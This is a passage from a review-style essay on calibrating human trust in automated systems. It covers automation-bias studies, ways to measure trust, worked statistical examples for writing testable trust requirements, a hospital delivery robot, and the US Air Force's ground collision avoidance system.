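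People may also carry trust over from other systems. Romeo and Conti describe an experiment with 45 participants in which Duan and colleagues found that people tended to apply what they had learned about one AI system to another, which they seldom do with human colleagues. A driver who has learned to rely on one manufacturer's system may expect the next car to be just as capable.

### Does overtrust explain the errors?

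Romeo and Conti's review doesn't support blaming all these errors on too much trust. In one study it covers, Küper and colleagues asked 223 dermatologists to classify skin lesions with the help of a program. Trust accounted for at most 24.1% of the variation in how much they relied on the program. That is a lot for a single psychological factor, but other causes and measurement error account for at least three-quarters of the variation.

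People even follow advice they rate poorly. Gaube and colleagues gave chest X-rays and diagnostic advice to 138 radiologists and 127 other doctors. The radiologists rated the advice as worse when it supposedly came from an AI system, but they relied on it anyway. Anchoring could explain this. Once people see an answer, they tend to look for evidence that supports it, whoever gave it. In an experiment by Agudo and colleagues, people judged a defendant's guilt with the help of an AI system. When the system was wrong, people who saw its view before forming their own were more likely to agree with it than those who formed their own view first.

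Cao and colleagues found that people stuck more closely to an AI system's suggestion when they had less time to make the final decision, and less closely when they had more time to study the problem beforehand. The effect was weaker in a spatial reasoning task, where people resisted the suggestions even under time pressure.

Three of the studies found no general automation bias. In one, by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, participants decided which teachers should lose their contracts, and they followed advice more readily when it matched ethnic stereotypes. The other two, on police officers and mental health decisions, also pointed to confirmation bias. Romeo and Conti answer that confirmation bias can't explain why people follow wrong advice they are reluctant to accept, as Gaube's radiologists did. That is fair, but it only shows that confirmation bias isn't the whole explanation either.

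Nearly half of the 19,774 participants in the review's 35 studies came from one experiment, by Horowitz and Kahn. The review searched for studies of automation bias or over-reliance, so it can't show how common these are compared with undertrust. Many of the studies also measured bias by how often people agreed with wrong advice, which counts people who would have made the same mistake alone. These problems affect estimates of how large the bias is, but there is still good reason to think that trust doesn't explain all of it and that some errors would remain even if everyone's trust were perfectly calibrated.

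### What a remedy has to do

A good remedy makes people more likely to follow right advice and less likely to follow wrong advice. Reducing trust alone doesn't achieve this. Suppose a system gives 100 pieces of advice and 80 are right. A user who follows 90% of it, without telling right from wrong, responds correctly 74 times, by following 72 right suggestions and rejecting 2 wrong ones. If a warning makes her follow only 70%, still without telling them apart, she responds correctly 62 times. If she instead follows 90% of the right advice and only half of the wrong advice, she responds correctly 82 times.

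What people say about a remedy is a poor guide to whether it does this, as the main results suggest:

| Remedy | Correct reliance | Stated trust or preference |
|---|---|---|
| Showing more of how the system works | Better in one experiment, worse in another | Trust rose where reliance improved |
| Showing uncertainty | Less protection from wrong advice than making people think first | People preferred it to being made to think |
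| Explaining each suggestion | Seldom better, sometimes worse | Trust often rose |
| Teaching people about the task or the system's errors | Less acceptance of wrong advice, or more checking | Little evidence |
| Telling people that their trust looks wrong | No better | Little evidence |
| Making people think before they see or accept advice | Less acceptance of wrong advice | Lower than for simple explanations |

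### Showing people more

*Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), an experiment at the University of Western Australia, compared two of these remedies. Students managed missions with uninhabited vehicles by agreeing or disagreeing with automated advice. Everyone used two displays, one that showed little about the automation and one that showed more. Half also received feedback when their trust seemed inappropriate, telling them to take their time and check the display carefully.

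The more transparent display made the students more accurate in accepting and rejecting advice. It also helped them decide faster, reduced their workload and increased their trust. The feedback, which reminded them to look harder, didn't improve accuracy, even with the more transparent display. Perhaps the students were already looking as carefully as they could, or needed to know what to look for. The experiment doesn't show which, and it tested only one kind of feedback.

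Transparency can also make people worse at detecting and correcting a system's mistakes. Wischnewski and colleagues cite an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and others in which it did so, possibly because participants had too much information to take in. Irlenbusch argues that information helps only if it lets people do something specific, such as tell a reliable system from an unreliable one or recognise a relevant limit. On this view, a display of the vehicles a car has detected would help the driver notice that it has missed one, while a long description of its sensors would not.

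A system can also report how confident it is, so that the user knows when to pay more attention. But its confidence may be wrong too. *Sometimes right, sometimes wrong* (2026) considers drivers whose automated car gives them confidence information that is only sometimes accurate. As an invented example, suppose a car needs help on 50 out of 1,000 stretches of road, and its display shows low confidence on 90 of them. If the display is good, those 90 include 45 of the 50 where the car needs help. The car then needs help on only five of the other 910, so a driver who relaxes there takes a small risk. If the display is poor and the 90 include only 25 of the 50, the car will need help 25 times while she is relaxed, five times as often. She can't tell by looking at the display whether it is good or poor, and she will need to see many failures before she finds out.

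Romeo and Conti's review contains little evidence that explanations help users catch errors, as designers often hope they will. In a study of 92 radiologists by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues, heat maps that highlighted parts of a mammogram helped only when the program was right. When the program was wrong, the heat maps tended to increase over-diagnosis, probably because the radiologists concentrated on the highlighted areas. Cabitza and colleagues found that explanations increased trust without improving diagnoses. In an experiment by Jacobs and colleagues with 220 psychiatrists choosing antidepressants, overly simple explanations were especially misleading when the advice was wrong.

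Vasconcelos and colleagues found an exception among 731 people solving mazes, where explanations could reduce overreliance if the task was hard and the explanation made the answer easy to check. This may explain why heat maps do badly. If a program draws its route through a maze, anyone can check whether the line crosses a wall. A heat map on a mammogram shows where the program found something suspicious, but the radiologist still has to decide whether it is a tumour.

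Explanations can also change how much people rely on an evacuation robot without necessarily matching that reliance to what the robot can do. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020) found that people in a simulation were more likely to follow a robot against the crowd if it explained itself. Following it would save lives if the robot were right, but could lead to deaths if it were wrong.

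### Training people and making them think

People who know the task well are better at spotting bad advice. Dikmen and Burns gave 40 students information about lending while they evaluated loans with an AI system, and the students then relied less on its wrong predictions. Kücking and colleagues tested 210 nurses and doctors and found that those trained in wound care were less likely to agree with false advice about wounds. The second result is weaker evidence for training, because people who chose the training may already have been more careful or more interested in wounds.

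Telling people that a system makes mistakes can also help. In a study of 93 people selecting job candidates, Kupfer and colleagues found that participants checked more when they knew about possible errors, and that those who checked more made better decisions. Emphasising participants' responsibility for the decision made no significant difference, which suggests that making an employee sign off on each decision may not prevent errors.

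The order in which people see a system's strengths and weaknesses affects how much they rely on it. Nourani and colleagues found that people who saw the weaknesses first made fewer errors of overreliance but underestimated what the system could do, while those who saw the strengths first relied on it too much. A training course might therefore do better to mix successes and failures and to show when each is likely, because a driver who practises only emergencies may end up switching the system off. Robinette's study suggests that one recent failure may not be enough to correct overreliance, especially if people can't tell what it implies about the next task.

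The strongest evidence for a way to reduce reliance on wrong advice comes from Buçinca and colleagues, who asked 199 people to suggest healthier ingredients for meals. Some had to make their own choice before they saw the AI system's suggestion. Others had to wait for it or ask for it. The rest either saw the suggestion immediately, with an explanation or a statement of uncertainty, or had no AI help. Making people choose first, wait or ask reduced their reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations or statements of uncertainty did, and people performed about as well when the suggestions were right. But they trusted and liked these designs less, and they tended to perform worst with the designs they rated highest.

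The reminder in the Australian experiment didn't work, but these designs did, possibly because a user can read a reminder and carry on as before. She has to make her own choice if the system withholds its advice until she does. The designs were most helpful to people who enjoy thinking hard, and those people may already need less help than others.

Deciding first can also cause problems. Cabitza and colleagues had doctors make a diagnosis before seeing the program's, and some stuck to their own view when the two conflicted. If the program agreed with them, they could become too ready to trust it later. Doctors who saw the program's diagnosis first were more accurate overall, but wrong advice influenced them more. A hospital with a very accurate program might therefore reasonably show its advice first, while one with a mediocre program should probably have doctors make their own diagnosis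 first.

### From the laboratory to years of use

For professionals who have time to think, the most promising combination is knowledge of the task, advice that is easy to check, and a design that makes them form their own view. Novices need the knowledge most, since they accept the most wrong advice. Experts still need help catching what a program misses, because experience didn't protect the radiologists from errors of omission. A driver at 75 mph can't form her own judgement before each movement of the steering wheel, so the design has to keep her attention on the road throughout. The NTSB recommended that Ford's monitor add up short distractions over time and distinguish a glance at a phone from one at the road. Those changes would fix the faults the NTSB found, but a driver can look at the road and still be thinking about something else.

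Nearly all of this evidence comes from short experiments. None of the publications that Wischnewski and colleagues surveyed included a field study. The laboratory studies averaged 72 participants, and 29 of these studies explicitly recruited students, while eight recruited experts. Irlenbusch reasonably argues that such experiments are good for identifying why people respond as they do, but that their results may not hold elsewhere. Field experiments avoid some of this problem, though their results may apply only to the organisation or task studied, or to the kind of people who chose to use the system.

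Errors are also much more frequent in the laboratory. Half of the single automated diagnoses in Bond's experiment were wrong. Someone who meets an error every few minutes is constantly reminded to check, so experiments like this may underestimate how far attention drifts when errors are months apart. Remedies may also wear off. A doctor who has to enter her own diagnosis first may think hard about it in the first week and type whatever comes to mind by the hundredth week, particularly if the program is nearly always right.

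Testing this would be slow but feasible. If the system fails once every 10,000 miles and each driver covers 6,000 automated miles a year, 100 drivers would together meet about 50 failures in ten months. Researchers could give half of the drivers a new display and compare how quickly the two groups responded. Carmakers are in the best position to run such a trial because they already have the cars on the road, but they would have to record what the system and the driver were doing before each failure. The NTSB found that no federal rule requires them to record this.

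## What should a trust requirement measure and aim for?

Even a carmaker with thousands of cars to study would have to decide what to measure and what result counts as success. It could ask drivers how much they trust the car, watch what they do, or record signals such as eye movements. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) found thirty measures in use. The most common kind was a questionnaire that researchers had written for their own study, which makes results hard to compare.

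### Asking people

The shortest questionnaires have one question. Muir and Moray had people rate their trust on a 100-point scale and then rate their confidence in that rating, though many later researchers dropped the second part. People can answer in seconds, so researchers can repeat the question during a task to track changes in trust. But each person decides what a rating of 70 means. It doesn't mean that she expects the system to succeed 70% of the time, so researchers can't tell whether she trusts the system too much by comparing her rating with its actual success rate.

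The best-known longer questionnaire is a checklist that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. People rate twelve statements from 1 to 7. Seven express trust, such as "The system is dependable", and five express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive". Many researchers reverse the answers to the distrust statements and average all twelve.

The checklist does pick up differences between systems. McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, had 270 people read about a self-driving car, a phone-plan assistant or a medical app that had worked either well or badly. Average trust in the car was 4.55 when it had worked well and 2.95 when it hadn't, and the gaps for the other two products were slightly larger. The scores also strongly predicted whether people said they would use the product, but these people had only read about it and may not act as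 they said. McGrath and colleagues also tested a three-statement version, which gave similar results and is short enough to repeat during a task.

Averaging all twelve answers can hide what a person thinks. In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024) showed 1,485 people videos of a chatbot and an automated car, one behaving well and the other badly. A statistical model that treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one scale fitted the answers poorly. A model with two separate factors fitted better, though it still missed one of the researchers' targets for a good fit. A woman might give every trust statement a 6 because her car drives very well, and every distrust statement a 6 because she suspects that it reports her movements to an insurer. Once her distrust answers are reversed for scoring, her average is 4.3, close to that of someone who answers 4 throughout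 and has no strong feelings.

The split may come partly from wording, since people often answer negative statements differently from positive ones. Still, scoring the two sets separately takes little effort and would have shown this woman's suspicion. The trust statement "I am familiar with the system" is also odd, because someone who has had years of trouble with the system would agree with it and get a higher trust score.

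A more serious limitation is that people don't always act on the trust they report. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* cites an experiment by Wiegmann and colleagues in which people's estimates of an aid's reliability didn't match how they used it. In another, Schmitt and colleagues found such large differences between stated trust and behaviour that they described a "trust reliance paradox". Other studies found a close relationship between the two. A questionnaire is still the most direct way to learn about an attitude, but a good score doesn't show that a driver will take over when she should.

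### Watching what people do

Researchers can record behaviour without interrupting anyone, and behaviour is what causes or prevents accidents. It is harder to infer trust from it, because other things also affect what people do:

| Behaviour | Usual interpretation | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| Taking over control | Distrust | Confidence in one's own skill, or a wish to drive |
| Accepting advice | Trust | Heavy workload, habit, or having the same answer already |
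| Checking the system's work | Distrust | Checking is quick, or there is little else to do |
| Reacting slowly to an alarm | Trust, because the person wasn't prepared | Tiredness, or a difficult task |

Kohn and colleagues warn that busy people may leave a system in control because they have no attention to spare. A company could therefore raise its reliance figures by giving operators more work, even if their trust stayed the same or fell. Reliance can also come from habit. A driver who switches on lane-keeping every morning may not have considered for months whether she trusts it. Takeovers can understate distrust, because people are reluctant to switch between manual and automatic control and may put up with a system they distrust for some time before they act.

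Acceptance of advice is especially misleading when people would have reached the same answer alone. Suppose a doctor and a program each get 80% of yes-or-no cases right, and their errors are independent. They will agree in 68% of cases (64% where both are right and 4% where both are wrong) even if she never looks at its advice. As *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out, researchers can't infer reliance from cases where the person's first decision already matched the advice.

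The usual solution is to have people decide first, show them the advice and let them change their minds. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) then measures how often people switch when they were wrong and the advice is right, and how often they keep their answer when they were right and the advice is wrong. For example, a doctor might switch in 24 of 30 cases of the first kind and keep her answer in 4 of 10 cases of the second. Her scores are 80% and 40%, so she makes good use of right advice but follows wrong advice too often. Her overall switching rate of 75% wouldn't show this difference.

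This method changes the behaviour it measures, because people who decide before seeing the advice are less likely to follow it when it is wrong. If the real product shows its advice immediately, the test will make users look more careful than they are. A tester can avoid this by having one group decide alone and another decide with the advice on display, but she can then compare only groups, not individuals.

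### Gaze and other bodily signals

People tend to look less at automation they trust, and eye trackers can now record this without heavy headgear. Kohn and colleagues consider gaze the best established bodily measure of trust. It is most useful when monitoring the automated task means looking at a specific place, such as a gauge or the road ahead. Even then, a passenger may watch a car's display out of curiosity, and a driver may look away because of a text message. Gaze is therefore much better evidence of whether someone could notice a failure than of why they are or aren't looking.

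Skin conductance and heart rate are less direct measures of trust. Sweating increases with stress, but also with pleasant excitement and mental effort, so a nervous passenger and a delighted one may produce similar readings. Kohn and colleagues advise against using either signal as the main measure of trust until researchers have validated them further. Recordings of brain activity may eventually measure trust better, but they are still largely experimental.

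Kohn and colleagues recommend combining a behavioural measure with a questionnaire because each type of measure has different weaknesses. If drivers take over less often after a redesign and also report more trust, increased trust is a plausible explanation. If their reported trust hasn't changed, the tester should look for another cause, such as a heavier workload.

### Why average trust is the wrong target

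A company that has chosen a measure could require a high average score, or an average that matches the system's reliability. Most of the calibration studies that Wischnewski and colleagues surveyed set the weaker standard that people should trust a reliable system more than an unreliable one. People can meet this standard and still badly overtrust the unreliable system. A high correlation between trust and reliability doesn't rule out overtrust either. For example, people might believe that three systems succeed 70%, 80% and 90% of the time when the true figures are 50%, 60% and 70%. The correlation is perfect, but they overestimate every system by 20 percentage points.

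Matching users' average acceptance rate to the system's accuracy isn't enough. If a system is right 80% of the time and users accept 80% of its outputs at random, they respond correctly only 68% of the time, compared with 80% if they accepted everything.

An average can also hide what a redesign has changed. Suppose a system is right in 160 of 200 decisions, both before and after its designers change how it presents its outputs:

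| | Old design | New design |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted, out of 160 | 152 | 136 |
| Wrong outputs accepted, out of 40 | 30 | 12 |
| All outputs accepted | 91% | 74% |
| Correct responses | 81% | 82% |

Users now accept 12 wrong outputs instead of 30, but they also reject 24 right ones instead of 8. Neither the acceptance rate nor the number of correct responses shows this trade-off on its own. Acceptance fell by 17 percentage points, which a manager who wanted more trust would see as a failure, while the number of correct responses barely changed.

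*Beyond AI advice* (2026) separates two things that could have changed, namely how well people tell right advice from wrong and how ready they are to accept advice in general. Signal detection theory, a branch of statistics, measures the first as

d′ = z(share of right outputs accepted) − z(share of wrong outputs accepted)

where z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. In the example, d′ rises from 0.97 to 1.56, so users have become better at telling good outputs from bad. They have also become more cautious. On the theory's standard assumptions, the extra caution alone would have reduced correct responses to about 73%. The better judgement alone would have raised them to 85%, but users would still have accepted about 26 wrong outputs.

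Which design is better depends on how much harm each kind of error does. The new one prevents 18 wrong acceptances but causes 16 more wrong rejections, so it is better if a wrong acceptance is more than 16/18, or about 0.89, times as bad as a wrong rejection. Suppose the system proposes files to delete, and losing a needed file is ten times as bad as keeping a useless one. If the less harmful error counts as 1 and the other as 10, the total harm is 308 for the old design and 144 for the new one. If the system instead tells people when to leave a burning building, ignoring a real warning may be ten times as bad as obeying a false one. The total is then 110 for the old design and 252 for the new one.

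The requirement therefore has to specify how serious each error is, or at least set a separate limit for each. If it gives only a target for total acceptance, the designers will set the balance between the two errors themselves, perhaps without noticing.

### Trust with the right cause

Users can also have the right amount of trust for a bad reason. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, call trust warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. They define trustworthiness relative to a contract, which is what the user trusts the system to do. The contract might be to diagnose correctly, or not to discriminate by race, and a system can be trustworthy for one and not the other. Trust is warranted if changing the system's ability to keep the contract would change the user's trust.

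Their example is a program with a polished interface. Rich developers can afford both good interfaces and good models, so the two often go together. But someone who trusts the program because of its interface would trust it just as much if the model got worse, so her trust is unwarranted even if the model is excellent, although in that case it does her no harm.

This suggests an experiment. Researchers measure trust, make the system better or worse, and measure trust again. Jacovi and colleagues take the size of the change as a sign of how much of the trust was warranted. Here are some invented results for a medical program, on a 100-point trust scale:

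| Version | Good model | Handicapped model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 70 | 50 | 20 |
| With a friendly face and voice | 85 | 65 | 20 |
| With vague explanations | 80 | 60 | 20 |
| With explanations that users can check | 80 | 40 | 40 |

The face and voice add 15 points to trust in both models, so the extra trust doesn't depend on the quality of the advice. Vague explanations also raise trust in both, but by less. For example, a doctor might read that the program "considered all relevant factors", which sounds reassuring but could just as easily accompany a wrong diagnosis. Explanations that users can check raise trust in the good model and lower it in the bad one.

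The evidence on whether human-like styling increases trust is mixed. Wischnewski and colleagues describe an experiment by de Visser and colleagues in which people trusted more human-like systems more, and another by Christoforakos and colleagues that found no such effect. In a third, by Jensen and colleagues, people thought a human-like system was more benevolent but did not rely on it more. A designer can't assume that a friendly face is harmless or effective.

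The experiment can also make warranted trust look unwarranted. Most passengers will never examine a car's software, and may trust the car because an inspector approved it. If researchers secretly handicap the software after the inspection, the passengers' trust won't change, so it will look unwarranted. Yet Jacovi and colleagues accept expert opinion as a sound basis for trust. To test this trust, researchers would have to handicap the software before the inspection and see whether the inspector noticed. Wischnewski and colleagues treat reputation as a source of unwarranted trust, but it can also be a reasonable basis for trust if it would suffer when the system got worse, rather than being bought with advertising.

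A large change in trust also does not mean that people trust the system to the right degree. Suppose people think a system succeeds 95% of the time, and a fault then reduces its true success rate to 40%. If they lower their estimate to 75%, they have responded to the fault but still overtrust the system. A requirement should therefore cover both the cause of trust and its consequences.

People can trust only when they have something to lose, so Jacovi and colleagues argue that asking people whether they trust a program with a trivial task doesn't measure trust. By that standard, participants who watched videos or read descriptions reported at best how much they imagined they would trust the system. Researchers can't impair a real car with passengers in it, but they can use a simulator and pay participants for good decisions, so that participants have at least something to lose.

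### Is it manipulation to raise trust?

Sometimes people trust a useful system too little. Wischnewski and colleagues noticed that many healthcare studies aimed to raise trust regardless of what the system could do, and suspect this is because users in healthcare tend to undertrust automation. The case for raising trust can be strong. Suppose a program detects 90 of every 100 cases of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, but nurses act on only 60% of its correct alarms. They would respond to 54 cases. If the hospital persuaded them to act on 80%, they would respond to 72.

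The hospital might achieve this by giving the program a calm voice and a doctor's face. The objection is that this manipulates the nurses, because it changes what they do without giving them a reason. They would follow the program just as readily if an update made it worse. The company that sells the program also gains from their trust whether or not the patients do. Jacovi and colleagues consider avoiding unwarranted trust an ethical matter, and acknowledge that some organisations may not care about it unless regulation requires them to.

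A defender could reply that the nurses' distrust may be just as irrational. Perhaps they distrust the program because its alarm is shrill. A gentler sound would raise their trust whether or not the program was any good, so the increase would fail the handicapping test. But calling this manipulation seems wrong, because the hospital has only removed a bad reason for distrust, whereas using the doctor's face adds a bad reason for trust.

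It also helps to ask whether the hospital could tell the nurses what it was doing. If it shows them how the program performed on past patients from their own ward, they can know exactly why they are seeing the figures and still find them convincing. The doctor's face might lose its effect once they learned that someone had chosen it to win them over. This check isn't conclusive, since a pleasant voice may go on working after everyone knows why it is there, but a designer who would rather keep a technique secret has reason to doubt it. (That includes a robot that picks easy tasks first so that its user will trust it with hard ones.)

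The hospital should therefore begin with evidence that would look worse if the program were worse, such as its record on the ward. Some nurses may still refuse on principle to follow the program. They haven't misjudged it, so a requirement for calibrated trust gives nobody a reason to try to change the nurses' minds.

### Writing a requirement that someone can test

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of research on decisions made with AI advice, keeps measures of trust, reliance and appropriate reliance apart. A requirement needs the same precision. "Drivers shall trust the system appropriately" is untestable until its writer names the users, the situation, the measure, the threshold and the confidence. For a partly automated car, these might be:

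- Users: licensed drivers aged 18 to 80 who have used the system for at least a month.
- Situation: the car asks for a takeover at 70 mph on a dry motorway by day, after half an hour of automated driving.
- Measure: whether the driver is in full control within eight seconds.
- Threshold: at least 90% of such drivers succeed.
- Confidence: 95%.

Suppose a tester picks drivers at random from this group, tests each one once and sees no failures. She can then use Kalra and Paddock's calculation for miles without a death, with n drivers in place of n miles and a failure rate of 10%:

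0.9ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.9) ≈ 28.4

So she needs 29 drivers and no failures. Allowing one failure would take 46 drivers, and allowing two would take 61. She has to choose a plan before the test. A design that just falls short of the threshold has about a 5% chance of passing with 29 drivers, but that rises to about 38% if a company tests ten new groups and reports only the best result.

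Good designs also often fail small tests. If 95% of drivers can take over in time, the chance that 29 in a row will succeed is only 23%. And 90% is a low threshold if a missed takeover could kill someone. Raising it to 99% means testing 299 drivers, again with no failures.

The result applies only to the users and situation in the requirement. The tester needs 29 different drivers, because 29 takeovers by the same driver are evidence about that driver alone. The drivers also have to resemble the intended users, so a sample of students is poor evidence about 75-year-olds. If the requirement has to hold separately for three age groups, the tester needs at least 87 drivers, 29 from each group. Snow or darkness would need further tests.

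A trust condition also has to cover needless takeovers. A frightened driver who grips the wheel for the whole journey will easily pass a test of taking over in time, but he gets little benefit from the automation. The requirement could limit needless takeovers, for instance by specifying that at least 90% of drivers let the car complete an ordinary lane change without intervening. A short questionnaire would help to explain a failure, since a driver who was too slow to take over may have trusted the car too much or may just have slow reactions.

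To test a system that gives advice, the tester needs enough wrong outputs to see how people respond to them. Users of the redesigned system above accepted 12 of 40 wrong outputs, or 30%. Even if those 40 decisions were independent, she could be 95% confident only that the true rate was below about 44%. A more precise estimate requires more errors, and a good system makes few, so she will probably have to plant some. If she plants too many, users will become warier than they would be at work, and the design will look safer than it is.

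## How do engineers turn a trust goal into testable requirements?

A test can show whether drivers take over in time, but not what an engineer should build. Engineers can influence a driver's trust but can't program it. The usual method is to keep the trust goal at the top of the specification and derive requirements for the things engineers do control: how the system behaves, what it communicates, how users can control it, and what evidence they see of its track record.

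Software engineers already work this way with other goals. Abeywickrama and colleagues describe how engineers often turn a requirement into a specification by removing everything the machine can't control and relying on facts about its surroundings that hold whatever the machine does. For example, passengers should be able to leave a lift at their floor. A lift can't make anyone walk, so its specification requires only that the doors stay open for ten seconds, and the engineer assumes that people who want to get out will do so.

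Trust makes this harder because the machine's behaviour can change the people around it. An engineer may assume that nurses look at a robot's warning light, but they may stop looking once the robot has worked well for six months. *Engineering Digital Systems for Humanity* (De Sanctis, Inverardi and Pelliccione, 2024) calls for ways to measure trust and to specify systems that people will go on trusting over time, but it doesn't work out a requirement.

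### A hospital delivery robot

Suppose a hospital buys a robot to carry medicines and linen between wards. It navigates corridors well, but it can't recognise an emergency until somebody raises the alarm, and by then it may be blocking the emergency team. The trust goal is for staff to let the robot pass in corridors without watching it, but never to rely on it to get out of an emergency team's way.

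The engineer might derive five requirements from this goal. The thresholds are illustrative, and each test has enough trials to give 95% confidence, using the same calculation as for the drivers.

| Area | Requirement and threshold | Trust reason | Test | Assumption about users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour in corridors | Passes people at least 0.8 m away and at no more than 1 m/s, in 99% of passes | Staff can stop watching a robot that always passes in the same way | 299 passes on working wards, no failures | Staff judge the robot by how it passes them |
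| Behaviour in emergencies | Pulls in to the wall and stops within 5 seconds of an alarm, in 95% of alarms | Staff see that it doesn't try to work around an emergency team | 59 drills, no failures | Somebody raises the alarm promptly |
| Communication | A lit sign shows whether the robot will move by itself; 90% of staff read it correctly within 3 seconds | Staff who wrongly expect it to move will wait for it | 29 staff, one look each, no mistakes | Staff glance at the sign when they are busy |
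| User control | One person can push it clear of a bed within 5 seconds; 90% of staff succeed | Staff needn't rely on the robot if they can easily move it | 29 staff, one try each, no failures | Somebody has a free hand |
| Evidence | A ward screen shows how often the robot got in the way, separately for corridors and emergencies; 90% of staff know where it does worse | An overall figure would hide the robot's weakness | 29 staff, one question each after a month, no wrong answers | Staff read the screen or hear about it from colleagues |

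A robot could meet all five requirements while staff still trusted it too much or too little, so the engineer also has to test the goal itself. She could require that staff needlessly stop the robot in at most 5% of corridor meetings. She could also run drills in which the alarm doesn't reach the robot, and require that in at least 90% of them somebody pushes it aside without waiting for it to move. If these tests fail even though the robot meets every derived requirement, either an assumption in the last column is false or she has left something out.

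The assumptions need checking again after the robot has been in use, because its success can change how staff behave. Suppose the hospital has 200 emergencies a year, and in ten of them the robot is in the way before anyone has raised the alarm. If staff push it aside promptly nine times out of ten, it delays one emergency a year. But staff who have seen it pull in at every alarm may start to wait for it to move by itself. If they push it aside only half the time, it delays five. The emergency behaviour is still worth having, but the hospital should repeat the drills.

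### Taking control from a fighter pilot

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System is a real application of the method. When a fighter aircraft is about to hit the ground, the system takes control, pulls the aircraft up and gives control back to the pilot. It is meant to prevent crashes of working aircraft whose pilots are disoriented or have passed out under high acceleration.

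*Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust* (Niedober, Ho and colleagues, 2014) traces thirty years of work on an automatic system for avoiding ground collisions. Work began in 1984 with a version that measured height by radar and covered only some flight conditions. In the early 1990s engineers added a digital terrain map, so the system could compare the aircraft's predicted path with the ground ahead. Air Force funding ran out in 1996, and Sweden joined to keep the project going. In 2003 the Secretary of Defense told the armed services to halve their accidents. A study for the department found that ground collisions had continued at the same rate despite many warning systems, and that fighters could meet the target only with the automatic system. The Air Force planned to put it into service on the F-16 in the summer of 2014.

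Pilots had resisted it fiercely, according to ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a presentation from a society of air safety investigators. They can also switch it off. Its designers therefore ranked their three main requirements:

1. Do no harm to the pilot or the aircraft.
2. Do not impede the pilot's mission.
3. Avoid collisions with the ground.

Preventing collisions is the system's whole purpose, but it comes last in the order of priorities. FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System* describes open-source versions for civil aircraft that follow the same order. These versions turn themselves off if they can't verify their sensor readings of the aircraft's orientation, because a wrong recovery could fly the aircraft into the ground. If they aren't sure that a collision is imminent, they do nothing.

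A system designed around the ranking could still save more lives than one that intervenes more readily. Suppose a version that intervenes readily prevents 98% of ground collisions when it is on, but annoys 30% of pilots into switching it off. If all pilots run the same risk, it prevents about 69% of collisions overall. A version that intervenes less readily might prevent only 90% when it is on, but if 98% of pilots leave it on, it prevents about 88% overall.

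### The 1.5-second limit

Engineers can't test a "do not impede" requirement until they decide how early an intervention is too early. They had previously tried to set this limit as a height above the ground, but during flight tests in 1997 the team measured it in time. Pilots flew towards terrain in different conditions and pulled up when they reached the limit of their comfort. They then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they intended.

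Niedober and colleagues report that pilots would accept an automatic recovery if it was aggressive and began late. It could start no more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment when a hard pull-up would still clear the ground. A time limit works better than a fixed height because aircraft descend at different speeds. In 1.5 seconds, a fighter descending at 200 m/s loses 300 metres, while one descending at 20 m/s loses 30. A fixed height that suited the faster descent would trigger the system needlessly in the slower one.

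Engineers also used the limit to work out how accurate the rest of the system had to be. To be safe, the system has to start its pull-up early enough to allow for errors in its terrain map, its position and its prediction of the manoeuvre. These allowances must all fit into the 1.5 seconds. For an aircraft flying towards a cliff at 200 m/s, for example, a position uncertainty of 100 metres uses up half a second. Engineers had thus turned what pilots would tolerate into limits on map and sensor errors, which they could test without asking anyone about trust.

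The limit also ruled out a warning system. Earlier work had shown that an alert pilot needs at least two seconds to begin a proper recovery, so a useful warning has to come more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment. Niedober and colleagues conclude that no warning system can be free of nuisance, and that designers have to automate the recovery, which takes the controls away from the pilot. This conclusion may be a little too strong, because the limit was based on when pilots chose to pull up, and a pilot might mind an early warning less than an early takeover.

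### What pilots and engineers thought of it

*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) reports interviews with 15 test pilots, held once the system was flying, about why they trusted or distrusted it. They trusted it mainly because it avoided false alarms. They also mentioned that it was reliable in tests and that it recovers by rolling wings-level and pulling up at 5g, as they had been trained to do. They liked a pair of arrows on the head-up display that come together as a recovery approaches, which helped them anticipate it.

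These interviews are good evidence of what mattered to test pilots, who had seen the system work repeatedly, but weaker evidence of what caused their trust, since nobody compared pilots who had the arrows with pilots who didn't. In Niedober and colleagues' survey of 15 engineers, 80% were comfortable with a system that does the whole job and then tells the human what it did, and 65% of pilots in a companion study chose the same level. The engineers, who regarded some scepticism as part of their job, also marked their trust on a version of Lee and See's graph, and their average fell on the undertrust side.

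Lyons and colleagues warn that a pilot who can see from the arrows exactly how close he is to a recovery may fly lower and harder than he otherwise would, and count on the system to save him. The system's designers assumed that pilots would fly as they had before. The Air Force could test this assumption by comparing how often pilots come within, say, three seconds of a recovery with the arrows on and with them off.

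Operational pilots may react differently from test pilots. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems* announced a four-year field study of how operational pilots' trust develops, including their concerns and any benefits they notice. ASASI's 2017 slides count four confirmed saves, and those pilots must have left the system on. The FAA VAIL Project claims that no F-16 has had such an accident in the more than eight years since installation, though the project is promoting the technology.

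More recently, Wang (2025) reviewed more than 200 hours of test flights, made between 2021 and 2023 in an aircraft that can fly with or without a pilot. The review describes how people's trust in the system, and the level of trust they need before they rely on it, vary with conditions. *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (2026) considers fighters in which an autopilot manoeuvres while the pilot manages other combat tasks. It explores ways to calibrate the pilot's attention and influence her trust without adding much to her workload. A requirement based on attention would need an upper limit as well as a lower one, because a pilot who watches the autopilot all the time has no attention left for her other tasks.

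### Programming assurances into the machine

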